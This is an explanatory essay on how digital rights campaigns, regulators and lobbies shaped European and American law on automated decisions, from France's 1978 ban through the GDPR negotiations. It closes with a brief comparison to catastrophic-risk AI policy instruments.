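# How digital rights campaigns shaped the law on automated decisions, and what transfers to catastrophic-risk AI policy

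## What the rules cover and who fought over them

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes with no meaningful human involvement. Lenders refuse loans this way, welfare offices cut benefits, and ride-hailing companies block drivers' accounts. France restricted such decisions in 1978. *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020) describes this as an exceptional idea for its time. The European Union later extended a version of the rule to all its members. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018. The United States has no single equivalent, and its rules come from federal statutes, state laws, city ordinances and court rulings.

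NGOs, academics, unions and regulators have argued over these rules with companies and governments for about fifty years. More recently, other campaigns have sought laws to prevent mass harm from the most capable AI models. The older campaigns are an obvious precedent for the newer ones. How good a precedent they are depends on what they achieved, which is hard to judge without knowing how the rules work.

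### A refused loan, step by step

Suppose a woman applies for a €5,000 loan on a bank's website. The bank's software fetches her score from a credit bureau, a company that collects payment records and sells estimates of whether people will repay. Her score is below the bank's cut-off, so the software refuses the loan within seconds, without anyone at the bank looking at her application.

The score comes from profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data protection authorities until 2018, explained how this works in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). A company collects data, looks for correlations in it, and applies a correlation to an individual. For example, the bureau may have found that people with two missed phone bills default more often,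 and this applicant has missed two. Profiling and automated decisions often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A fine triggered by a speed camera is an automated decision that involves no profiling. A mortgage officer who reads a credit score and then weighs the whole file relies on profiling, but the officer makes the decision.

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first had the chance to interpret it in December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court identified three conditions that must all be met for Article 22(1) to apply.

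There must be a decision. The bank's refusal clearly is one, since recital 71 of the GDPR, part of the explanatory preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Whether the bureau's score is also a decision is a harder question, which the CJEU considered in *OQ*. A lender had refused a loan to OQ, who then asked the German credit bureau SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU held that the score is a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody would owe OQ an explanation, because the bureau could say it had decided nothing and the lender generally would not have the information. The applicant in the example may therefore have been subject to two automated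 decisions, one by the bureau and one by the bank.

For Article 22 to apply, the decision must also rest solely on automated processing. Nobody read this application, so the bank has no defence on that point. In the Working Party's view, adding a clerk at the end of the process would take the decision outside the article only if the clerk had the authority and competence to change the result. The clerk should also consider all the relevant data. A clerk who routinely applies the score would not be enough. Even a clerk who meets the Working Party's standard may not help the bureau. In *OQ* the Court asked whether SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and looked at the lender's conduct only to see how much the score mattered. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused in almost all cases when the score was poor.

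The third condition is that the decision must have a legal or "similarly" significant effect. A legal effect changes someone's rights or status, as when an agency denies a benefit that the law grants or a company cancels a contract. A loan applicant usually has no legal right to the loan, so the refusal has to qualify as similarly significant. The Working Party's examples of such effects include those on eligibility for credit and access to health services, jobs and university places. Most targeted advertising does not qualify. The sums apparently need not be large. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes how an Austrian court applied these provisions to a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract worth €10 a month.

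If all three conditions are met, the refusal is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions in Article 22(2) applies. The bank cannot rely on its "legitimate interests", a flexible ground that companies use to justify much other use of personal data.

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract. The bank would probably argue that it cannot answer thousands of applicants by hand. The Working Party accepts that volume can make automation necessary, and gives the example of an employer with tens of thousands of job applications. It does not accept the argument where a less intrusive method would work as well, so a bank whose branch staff already handle the same loans would have a weaker case.
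- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. In *OQ* the German court doubted that German law did so, because the relevant provision regulates the use of scores and is silent on their creation. The CJEU left that question to the German court.
- The applicant has given explicit consent.

Article 22(4) sets a stricter test for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

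If the bank relies on contract or consent, it must let the applicant ask for a person to intervene, give her side and contest the refusal. The reviewer must have the power to reverse the refusal and should consider everything relevant, including anything she adds. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide safeguards, and the CJEU treated these same rights as the minimum. The reviewer can still refuse the loan.

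### The access right, and three kinds of rule

If the applicant wants to know why she failed, she can ask under Article 15(1)(h) whether the decision was automated. She can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require the company to provide the same information without being asked.

The GDPR does not specify how much information about an automated decision is "meaningful". *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explaining a system from explaining a single decision, using credit scoring as an example. Before any decision, a lender can describe the kinds of data its model uses and what the score affects, such as the interest rate. It can tell an applicant her score, the data that counted in her case and their weights only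 after the decision. The paper concludes that the GDPR guarantees only an explanation of the system. In February 2025 the CJEU went further and found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15(1)(h), covering both the mechanism and its result. Handing over a formula does not satisfy this right, because few people could understand it. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the outcome, for example that the applicant would have passed without two missed phone bills. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

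So the applicant's protection mixes three kinds of rule, and it matters a great deal which kind a campaign obtains.

A ban on automated decisions binds a bank even if no customer objects. The CJEU reads Article 22(1) of the GDPR as such a ban, a point lawyers had disputed since 2016. An individual right, such as the right to human review, helps only people who know about it and use it. A disclosure duty requires the bank to explain its decision but does not otherwise restrict it.

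German regulators have imposed large fines for breaches of the disclosure duty. The Berlin regulator fined a bank €300,000 because it would not give a customer comprehensible reasons for an automated credit card refusal, according to the city's notice *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. The bank was Deutsche Kreditbank, and the customer had a good credit history and a high income, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR penalties. Hamburg's regulator imposed a €492,000 fine in a similar case in September 2025, according to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

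Legislators can also change the kind of rule while keeping much of the vocabulary. Since February 2026, British law has permitted significant automated decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve sensitive data (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU's new consumer credit directive adds a rule for credit alone, giving borrowers a right to human intervention where a credit check "involves" automated processing (text reproduced on the legal site LawPlayer). Because the wording omits "solely", the right would still apply if a clerk made the final decision. The directive required member states to apply the new rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023).

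### Who the actors are

Digital rights groups are NGOs that campaign on privacy, surveillance and the use of technology on people. European Digital Rights (EDRi) lobbies the EU institutions from Brussels on behalf of a network of such groups, noyb in Vienna specialises in complaints and lawsuits, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation works mainly in the United States. Civil rights groups, which are most prominent in the American debate, focus on discrimination and usually complain that a scoring model treats Black applicants or poor neighbourhoods worse. Unions represent people whom software hires, schedules, pays or dismisses, including drivers and couriers who work through apps.

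Academics supply definitions, evidence and legal readings, but their work does not always help campaigners. Wachter and colleagues, for example, set out to refute a claim about the GDPR that researchers, journalists and government bodies had been enthusiastically repeating.

Data protection authorities are independent public regulators that investigate complaints, impose fines and publish guidance. They therefore both enforce the rules and take part in the argument over what the rules mean. They can also end up opposing the person who complains. The authority in the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she challenged that rejection in court.

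Industry associations and company-backed think tanks respond to the same drafts as the NGOs. When the Working Party published its draft guidelines for comment in October 2017, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank with corporate members, submitted a detailed response.

### How the rules get made

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts and proposes EU laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of ministers from national governments, then amend the proposal. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, Parliament and the Council have equal standing under the ordinary legislative procedure. Once each has a position, negotiators from the three institutions agree on a common text in a trilogue, which Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes as a closed-door negotiation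 that often fixes the final shape of the law.

The Commission proposed a recent amendment to the EU's AI Act on 19 November 2025, negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to the policy database Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports that on 13 May the governments' representatives confirmed the deal and prepared a letter promising that the Council would approve Parliament's position if Parliament adopted the agreed text. By the time of a public vote, then, there is little left to bargain over. Groups that want to change a text do better to reach the Commission before it publishes its proposal, or members of Parliament and national ministries before the trilogue negotiations.

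A regulation such as the GDPR applies directly in every member state. A directive, such as the one on consumer credit, sets requirements that each state must write into national law. A national judge who is unsure what an EU rule means can refer the question to the CJEU, which answers it and sends the case back. The CJEU's press release on the SCHUFA cases (2023) explains that the answer binds other national courts facing the same issue. A case brought by one refused borrower can therefore change the law across the EU.

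Campaigners can influence American rules at more points. A federal statute needs a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. States pass their own laws, and their regulators add detail. California's privacy regulator, for example, finalised rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and companies must comply from January 2027, according to Rijo. Cities can also regulate within the limits of state law. People also challenge automated decisions in court under older guarantees such as due process and the ban on discrimination. Two recurring fights are over preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one, and the private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a breach without waiting for a regulator.

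### Catastrophic-risk AI policy

Catastrophic-risk AI policy means rules to prevent mass harm from the most capable AI models. Such harm could happen because someone misuses a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or because its developers lose control of it. The rules apply mainly to frontier developers, the companies that train those models.

Proposals and laws in this area use four main instruments. The first is a duty to publish a safety framework, in which the developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The second is incident reporting, which requires developers to tell the authorities when something goes seriously wrong. The third is outside evaluation, which lets people who do not work for the developer test a model. The fourth and strongest is a government power to block a model or withhold approval until the developer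 meets certain conditions.

Safety frameworks and incident reports are disclosure duties, and a blocking power is a ban that officials apply model by model. The individual right has no counterpart in catastrophic-risk policy. A borrower who is refused a loan knows it and can complain, but a disaster that has not yet happened has no victim who could do the same.

### Judging a win

Campaigners and their opponents both have reasons to exaggerate what a campaign achieved, so the test of a win has to start by comparing a group's earlier written demands with the law as enacted. The next step is to compare that law with its enforcement, using rulings, fines and compliance figures. A group whose demand became law has won less than it appears if nobody enforces that law.

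Whether a campaign succeeded can depend on when it is judged. Wachter and colleagues found that an earlier draft of the GDPR included a right to an explanation of specific decisions and that the final text left it out, apparently on purpose. Campaigners for that right had lost in 2016, but the CJEU's ruling of February 2025 gave them most of it through a different article.

Campaigners' influence on the rules is harder to establish than the outcomes. In a 2026 position paper, EDRi objected to a Commission proposal under which Article 22 would no longer have been a prohibition with limited exceptions. The change was then missing from a draft that national governments were discussing. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi took this as a sign that policymakers were listening to civil society, academics, data protection authorities and other experts. That may be right, but it credits many groups at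 once, governments could have had their own reasons, and the draft was not law. No digital rights group submitted observations to the Court in *OQ*, which is among the most important rulings on Article 22. The judgment lists only OQ, the state of Hesse, SCHUFA, four national governments and the Commission.

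## 1970 to 1995: the first rules on decisions by computer

### SAFARI and the French law of 1978

France's limit on automated decisions grew out of a newspaper story about government record-keeping. In 1973 the French government started secret work on SAFARI, a plan to give every citizen one number and use it to link the records that different departments held, according to the news site TechCentral.ie. *Le Monde* revealed the plan on 21 March 1974 under the headline "SAFARI ou la chasse aux Français" ("SAFARI, or the hunt for the French"). An official report on the government website Vie publique cites the article as typical of the decade's fears about the state.

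The prime minister barred departments from linking more files without his permission and had the justice minister set up a commission. The government also renamed the database. Vitalis notes in *Informatique et liberté* that the commission worked in public, unlike the expert groups before it. The new Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) recorded that the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on law, had made proposals in 1971 and that the justice ministry had done its own studies in 1972, but the government had not decided what to do with either. So the article forced a decision, though the idea of a law probably came before it.

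The commission heard the main union confederations, the employers' federation, lawyers and computer professionals. It looked for cases where computers had already harmed people's freedoms and found few. For instance, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to distrust, but did not yet use automated files. The commission recommended acting anyway, because computers were spreading fast (the number in government offices more than doubled between 1970 and 1974) and most safeguards would take effect only gradually.

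On decisions, the commission worried about the computer's reputation for never making mistakes. A program will process wrong data or apply a biased rule just as it would correct data or a fair rule, and whoever uses the result has an interest in presenting it as beyond dispute. One of the commission's examples was a business owner refused credit because of a program he did not know and data he could not check. It wanted people to use computers to prepare decisions about human situations, but to make the decisions themselves.

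The government's bill of August 1976 turned part of this into a ban. It barred courts and public authorities from basing a decision that involved judging human behaviour solely on automated processing, but left private companies free to do so. By 17 November 1977, when the Sénat passed its *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), the ban also covered private decisions, and the Act of 6 January 1978 kept this broader ban.

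Djeffal rightly calls this a substantial widening, but the ban also narrowed from one text to the next. The 1976 ban applied to any automated processing, while the 1978 ban applied only to processing that defined the person's "profile or personality". An office that suspended driving licences automatically after a fixed number of offences would arguably have breached the 1976 version but not the 1978 one. The Act was stricter for courts, since judges could not rely on such a profile even as one consideration among several. Article 3 gave people a right to know and dispute the data and logic behind automated results used against them, an ancestor of the GDPR's right to information about the logic involved.

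The legislators were regulating something they expected but had hardly seen. Djeffal draws on the 1977 report by the senator Jacques Thyraud, who pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States, a forerunner of the later American dispute over software that predicts reoffending. Thyraud conceded that human decisions are fallible, but the fear was that decisions would lose their humane character and that officials would take part in a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where someone had to interpret the law. Databases already worried the senators, while automated decisions were still a future scenario. Few organisations had a working system to defend, which may help explain why the ban passed without exceptions. Some of the pressure was for a stricter law. In *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique*, a rival bill from the Communist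 group in the Senate, Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe (1977) objected to exemptions for state security.

The Act also created the CNIL, France's data protection authority, which took office in December 1978.

### How regulators used the border

During the 1980s the CNIL and some of its counterparts abroad could restrict exports of personal data, so that companies could not escape a national law by sending their files to a country without one. The political scientist Abraham Newman argues in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008) that the authorities used this power, their expertise and their contacts with one another to bring about the Data Protection Directive of 1995, the EU law that the GDPR later replaced.

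The CNIL used this leverage in 1989. Because Italy had no data protection law, the CNIL let Fiat's French subsidiary send personnel records to Turin only if the parent company promised by contract to protect them. Any firm with offices in several countries could expect similar demands. The European Community had set a deadline of the end of 1992 for its single market, so the authorities could in effect offer the European Commission a choice between common rules they found acceptable and a market in which data could not cross some borders. Newman stresses that the Commission, powerful member states and industry had all resisted such rules. In 1981 the Commission had only recommended that governments ratify Convention 108, a data protection treaty drawn up by the Council of Europe, a separate organisation.

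The text the Commission eventually put forward fits this account. The first article of the European Commission's *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) required every member state to protect personal data, and in return barred states from restricting the flow of data to other members on data protection grounds. The authorities gave up their power to block transfers inside the Community in exchange for a common standard. The proposal applied the same restriction to outside countries, banning transfers to those that lacked adequate protection, with limited exceptions.

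A simpler explanation is that the Commission wanted a single market and would have legislated once enough business depended on data. The documents cannot rule this out, because the Commission justified the directive in market terms. Newman's explanation fits the timing better, since the Commission had held back for years and acted soon after regulators began to obstruct transfers. But it explains why there was a directive, not everything in it. Fiat's personnel files gave nobody a reason to care about automated decisions, and neither Convention 108 nor Germany's early data protection laws had any rule on them.

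### Article 15, draft by draft

That rule came from France. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, found that fewer than a handful of countries had one before the Directive, among them Portugal from 1991 and Spain from 1992. The Commission's first draft, of 1990, followed the French wording closely but dropped the special rule for courts and turned the ban into an individual right. People would have a right, without exceptions, not to be subject to an administrative or private decision that assessed their conduct if its sole basis was automatic processing of data "defining his profile or personality".

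In March 1992 the European Parliament approved the directive almost unanimously, with many amendments. One allowed automated decisions if the person had requested or consented to the assessment, or if there was a contract or a similar relationship of trust. To compensate, Parliament added a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an unfavourable result. The consent exception could have exempted almost any decision that begins with an application form, because the bank or employer could print a consent clause on the form.

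The Commission rejected it in October 1992 on much the same grounds. It reasoned that a job-seeker and an employer are not on equal terms, so "neither consent nor the hope of a contract" would protect the applicant. (The GDPR later brought consent back.) The Commission did accept automated decisions connected with a contract if the person got what they had asked for, or if there were safeguards that included a chance to defend their point of view. In its example of credit scoring, a bank could approve loans by score alone, but if the score was poor, it might delay its answer until staff had made a "flesh-and-blood" study of the case. This exception removed every approval from the rule, and for refusals it replaced the right to avoid an automated decision with something closer to a right to have the decision reviewed.

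Another exception covered decisions authorised by a law that contained safeguards, so governments could exempt their own tax and benefit systems by statute.

The Commission also narrowed the scope. The decision had to affect the person adversely, which excluded choosing by computer who receives a sales brochure. It had to apply a personality profile, which excluded a cash machine refusing money to someone over their credit limit. But the Commission would not let an employer reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test, or even rank applicants by that test alone.

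Governments in the Council disagreed about whether to have a rule at all, according to a legal commentary that Djeffal cites. Their common position of 1995 kept the rule and loosened some of the limits the Commission had put on it. It dropped the words "adversely" and "personality profile", and the rule now covered decisions with legal or significant effects that evaluated "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. But the Council weakened the safeguard in the exception for contracts. Under the Commission's text, safeguards "must include" a chance for the person to defend their point of view. The Council's text gave this only as an example, introduced by "such as", so a state could accept some other measure and a lender might never have to hear the applicant.

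The final Directive kept this version as Article 15, and Article 12 added a right to know the logic involved. Every member state had to have a rule on automated decisions. Bygrave thought the contract exception rested on a mistake, because people can get what they asked for and still get a bad result. Software might offer a borrower a smaller loan than a full assessment would have justified, or an employer might hire someone based on a personality test that missed their fitness for a better job. Neither person would have a claim under Article 15.

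### Why hardly anyone used it

The CJEU never ruled on the meaning of Article 15 in the more than twenty years before the GDPR replaced it. Bygrave returned to the subject in 2017 with Isak Mendoza, and they wrote that authorities rarely enforced the right and companies could easily get around it.

Bygrave had anticipated this problem in 2000, when he compared the article to a house of cards. It set the three conditions that Article 22 still sets and a fourth, that the processing evaluate personal aspects of someone. The right applied only if all four were met, and the drafting left most of them unclear. The requirement that a decision be based "solely" on automated processing was the easiest to avoid, because a company could have an employee sign off the result. Bygrave thought, as the Working Party later did, that a token signature should make no difference, but there was little authoritative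 guidance to support that view. Decisions with no human involvement also still seemed far from widespread.

The change from a ban to a right weakened the protection further. States could choose how to implement the article. Belgium prohibited the decisions outright, while Norway, which is outside the EU but also adopted the rule, left it to each person to object. Under the Norwegian approach, an automated refusal was lawful unless the applicant found out about it and complained. Even then, on Bygrave's reading, the company had to review the criteria it had used but did not have to change them.

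### The American path

By then, American loan applicants had held different rights for about twenty years. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, a lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the credit bureau, and the applicant can find out what is in the file and dispute it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act followed in 1974, after women's groups complained that lenders refused married women credit in their own names. In 1976 Congress extended it to race and other grounds and gave rejected applicants a right to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender cannot simply reply that the applicant's score was too low.

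Neither statute prevents a lender from deciding by computer. But both apply however the lender decided, so applicants keep their rights even if a clerk signs the decision, and both allow individuals to sue. They were probably more useful than Article 15 to someone who wanted to know why a bank had refused her.

Many Americans had wanted something much broader. *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law* (Ozer, 2025) traces the debate to the 1960s, when a proposed National Data Center caused alarm much as SAFARI later did in France. In 1968 the law professor Arthur Miller said there was some sensitive data that "we just shouldn't collect". Senator Sam Ervin held eleven hearings on government databanks in 1971, and a group of computer workers, Computer People for Peace, asked the senators for limits on collection and a right to have data deleted. In November 1972, 62.9% of California voters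 chose to add to the state constitution a right to privacy that bound businesses as well as government. The state's supreme court made the right much harder to enforce in 1994, in a case about drug tests for college athletes.

The federal result was narrower. An advisory committee to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare met from April 1972 and published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* in 1973. Some members wanted to limit what organisations could collect, and some warned that the notice model of the Fair Credit Reporting Act was already failing. The committee settled on fair information principles, which it wanted to bind companies as well as government. The principles dealt mainly with openness and fair handling and left most collection unrestricted. Ozer could not establish why the members settled for this, because the transcripts of the final meetings are missing.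 The chair, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, later said he had steered towards solutions that "could be accepted by the real world".

Congress took up the principles after the Watergate scandal, and a compromise with the Ford White House shaped the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act covered only federal agencies, and a temporary commission was to study the private sector. The commission reported in July 1977. It treated the cost to business as the most compelling competing interest and, in Ozer's judgement, recommended no meaningful protection against companies. Four months later the French Senate voted for a ban that covered private-sector decisions.

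Ozer blames the American outcome on the war on drugs, which pulled activists into fights over police surveillance, and on the scholar Alan Westin and Ware, who both lent their authority to procedural safeguards, Ware from inside the official committees. Ozer founded the technology programme of the American Civil Liberties Union's Northern California branch and writes as an advocate, and it is hard to know how much two individuals mattered. The 1974 compromise is firmer evidence because it shows when companies were dropped from the law.

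Two further differences seem relevant to automated decisions in particular. The American proposals that Ozer describes covered what organisations could collect, keep and pass on, but not limits on decisions by computer, so Congress did not have to reject the French idea. The Privacy Act also created no permanent authority like the CNIL. If Newman is right, European regulators were still pressing for common rules fifteen years after the SAFARI scandal, whereas the American commission published its report and closed.

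The Directive's ban on data transfers to countries without adequate protection could in principle have extended Article 15 to the United States. But the "safe harbor" agreement that the EU and the United States concluded in 2000, which set the conditions under which American companies could receive European data, did not include the principle behind Article 15. Bygrave concluded that the EU would probably not require it of other countries either.

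## 2009 to 2016: the negotiation of Europe's data protection regulation

Few people used the 1995 rule on automated decisions, and profiling spread, above all in online advertising. Criticism of that industry helped persuade the European Commission to replace the Directive, according to *The Politics of Datafication* (Hildén, 2019), a study of lobbying on the GDPR. The Commission consulted the public in 2009 and 2011 and published its proposal on 25 January 2012.

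Business groups dominated both consultations, yet Hildén found the proposal closer to what civil society had asked for. Laurer and Seidl (2020), in *Regulating the European data-driven economy*, credit the data protection institutions already in place, which had strengthened the Commission officials who favoured strict rules. The privacy side did well in this first round, before the public was paying much attention.

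### What happened to the profiling rule

Djeffal reprints the successive drafts. The Commission's Article 20 kept the structure of the old rule. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant measure based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts and for laws that contained safeguards. It mentioned human intervention only as an example of a safeguard.

The Commission also added the exception for consent that it had rejected in 1992. To protect weaker parties such as job-seekers, it proposed a separate article under which consent would not count if there was a clear imbalance between the two sides.

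Parliament's version of March 2014 was much stricter. Everyone could object to profiling, and companies had to tell people prominently about this right. Profiling with legal or similarly significant effects could not be based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. A person had to assess the case and explain the decision, even if the customer had consented or the contract made the profiling necessary. Djeffal considers this stricter than the French law of 1978, which, outside the courts, covered only decisions based on automated processing alone.

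The governments in the Council agreed on their negotiating draft in June 2015, then bargained with Parliament and the Commission in the trilogue. The Council's formal position of April 2016 followed these talks, and its wording matches the final Article 22 except for a corrected cross-reference.

| | Commission, 2012 | Parliament, 2014 | Council's formal position and final Article 22, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
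| Scope | Significant measures based solely on automated evaluation or prediction of personal aspects | All profiling, with stricter rules if the effects are significant | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with or without profiling |
| Exceptions | Contract, express legal authority, consent | The same, but the contract must make the profiling necessary | Necessary for a contract, legal authority, explicit consent |
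| Human role | Intervention, as one possible safeguard | Assessment in every significant case | Intervention on request, under the contract and consent exceptions |
| Explanation of the decision | Not required | Required | Not required by the article |
| Sensitive data | Cannot be the sole basis | Cannot be the sole basis, and discriminatory profiling is banned | Cannot be used, except with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest, and with safeguards |

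Under Parliament's text, the bank that refused the woman a €5,000 loan could not have done so on her score alone. Someone would have had to look at her application and tell her the reasons, even if she did not complain. A clerk who always followed the score would not have been enough, because the decision would still have been predominantly automated. Under Article 22, the bank can refuse her automatically if it can rely on the contract exception or her consent, and she then has to ask if she wants a person to review the decision.

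The word "predominantly" would have dealt with the problem Bygrave pointed out in 2000, that a company could escape the rule by having an employee sign off on the result. It would also have led to new disputes, because Parliament's article did not say how much weight a score could carry before a decision was based predominantly on it. The CJEU faced a similar question over credit scores in 2023.

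The final text did improve on the Commission's draft. Article 22 introduces its list of safeguards with "at least", where the Directive and the Commission's draft had "such as", so a company relying on contract or consent cannot substitute another safeguard for human intervention. Governments have more discretion, because a law authorising the decision need only contain "suitable measures". The contract exception now applies only if the decision is necessary for the contract, a condition that was in Parliament's version but not the Commission's. The final rule also covers automated decisions that do not evaluate anyone's personal characteristics, which the Directive did not cover.

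The duty to explain decisions that Parliament had put in the profiling rule survived only in recital 71, which is not binding. But Parliament had also made a less conspicuous amendment to a different article, on what companies must tell people, requiring "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated processing. That phrase stayed in the regulation, and in 2025 the CJEU used it to find a right to an explanation.

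### The two lobbies

Companies had money and contacts. According to *How the Snowden Revelations Saved the EU General Data Protection Regulation* (Rossi, 2018), Facebook's team included Richard Allan, a former British MP, and Erika Mann, who had been a German member of the European Parliament (MEP) for fifteen years. While in office, Mann had founded a forum where MEPs met technology companies. The American government sided with the companies, and its ambassador to the EU warned diplomats in December 2012 that the regulation would slow transatlantic trade.

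Companies could also lobby through several associations at once. According to *The Lobby-tomy* (Kreiken, 2016), a report by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Microsoft belonged to nine of the associations in a single coalition, the Industry Coalition for Data Protection. Bits of Freedom had used freedom of information law to obtain more than 150 lobbying documents sent to the Dutch government. By its count, only three clearly favoured stronger data protection. Bits of Freedom had written two of them, and a European consumer association had written the third.

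Bits of Freedom was a party to the fight, so its ratings of the documents deserve some caution. The letters about profiling are more useful, because they contain specific requests:

- TechAmerica Europe, an association of technology companies with American parents, wanted the rule to apply only if profiling "severely affects" someone. It gave the denial of insurance cover as an example of what the rule was for.
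- Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, wanted amendments so that the rule would not restrict the risk assessments behind insurance premiums.
- Banks wanted the definition of profiling to leave out software that looks for unusual use of a product, which they use to detect fraud.

The other side consisted of EDRi (which then had more than thirty member organisations), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) and national groups such as La Quadrature du Net in France. EDRi welcomed the Commission's proposal as a first step. Albrecht, the MEP in charge of the file, later wrote that consumer organisations often could not reach MEPs because industry lobbyists had filled the MEPs' diaries.

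Data protection authorities broadly supported the proposal too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's institutions and advises them on new laws, called it "a huge step forward" in March 2012. Its opinion and that of the Article 29 Working Party were the regulators' formal contribution to Parliament's work. The regulators could do little more than give opinions because, as Rossi points out, the Directive had ended their power to block data exports to other member states.

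The privacy side did have the rapporteur, the MEP who drafts Parliament's position and steers it through. He was Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green with a law degree. According to Moulonguet's *What drives the European Parliament?* (2016), political groups spend points to obtain reports, and the Greens saved theirs for this one. Some other groups objected to giving such an important file to a small party and forced a vote on the appointment. Albrecht and his office then drafted the compromise amendments themselves, though committee officials often help with such drafting.

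The draft regulation had also gone to the civil liberties committee (LIBE) rather than to the industry or internal market committees. One MEP's assistant told Moulonguet that under another committee "we would have ended up with very little rules on protection".

### LobbyPlag and the copied amendments

MEPs tabled 3,998 amendments, by Moulonguet's count. To find out where they came from, Austrian digital rights activists, including Max Schrems, who later founded noyb, helped set up a website called LobbyPlag. It compared the amendments word for word with lobbying papers, 76 of which had leaked.

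The most striking match was in the definition of pseudonymous data, meaning records in which a code replaces the person's name. Five MEPs from two groups on the right tabled a definition identical to one proposed by AmCham EU, the lobby of American companies in Europe. Companies wanted this separate category because it could come with lighter duties.

A recital in Parliament's adopted text applied the idea to profiling. It presumed that profiling based on pseudonymous data does not significantly affect people, so an advertiser that tracked someone by a device number could have escaped the strict provisions. The toughest version of the rule therefore had a large loophole, which industry had lobbied for.

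Three Green and Pirate MEPs also took large parts of their amendments from the privacy groups EDRi and Bits of Freedom. Copying therefore seems to reflect how much MEPs on every side depend on outsiders for legal drafting, and by itself it is weak evidence of which lobby is winning.

LobbyPlag also rated more than 3,100 amendments tabled in the LIBE committee. It judged that 1,263 weakened privacy, 943 strengthened it and 953 did neither. Greens, social democrats and the left mostly proposed stronger rules, while the centre-right, liberals and conservatives mostly proposed weaker ones. *David and Goliath* (2019) charts 2,179 of the amendments and describes the same pattern.

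These were campaigners' ratings of what MEPs proposed, and most proposals fail. Hildén used plagiarism software to compare the leaked papers with the amendments that Parliament adopted. EDRi's paper was the closest match, at 16%. AmCham's was at 12%, but most of that was standard phrases or the Commission's own wording, and only one passage was close enough to count as copying. The percentages are rough because the software also counted text that lobbyists had quoted from the Commission's draft. Copied wording seems mostly to have disappeared before Parliament's final vote, though ideas such as pseudonymous data remained.

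### Snowden and "quiet politics"

In the spring of 2013 Albrecht thought he was losing. On 29 May he complained that Parliament was only managing "to water down existing law". On 6 June Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, said she would not go below the protection of the 1995 Directive, which suggests she thought she might have to retreat that far. The next day *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* published documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other companies.

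Rossi explains what followed with the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics", which holds that business loses power over an issue as the public pays more attention to it. Politicians who think voters are not interested rely on companies for expertise and hope to be rewarded for a healthy economy. When an issue gets heavy news coverage, they look for other advice, because they could lose their seats by siding with business.

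To measure salience, Rossi searched two leading newspapers in each of the EU's five largest countries (France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom) for articles and opinion pieces on internet privacy or the GDPR. In the period he searched, January 2012 to March 2014, coverage tripled after the leaks. Meanwhile, the companies had to distance themselves from the American government, which had been lobbying alongside them, and centre-right MEPs began calling for a clause against NSA surveillance.

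The LIBE committee adopted Albrecht's report in October 2013 with one vote against and either 48 (Rossi) or 51 (Moulonguet) in favour. Albrecht told *Time* that he had not expected the committee to agree within two hours to his amendments strengthening privacy. In March 2014 the full Parliament passed the report by 621 votes to about ten.

Laurer and Seidl reach a similar conclusion using discourse network analysis, which links actors who take the same public positions so that coalitions show up as clusters. Their network had 103 actors, according to Hildén. Before June 2013, the GDPR's supporters formed a smaller and looser cluster than its opponents. Afterwards, the supporters' cluster was stronger and denser. Laurer and Seidl conclude that this "salience shock" saved the regulation from being watered down.

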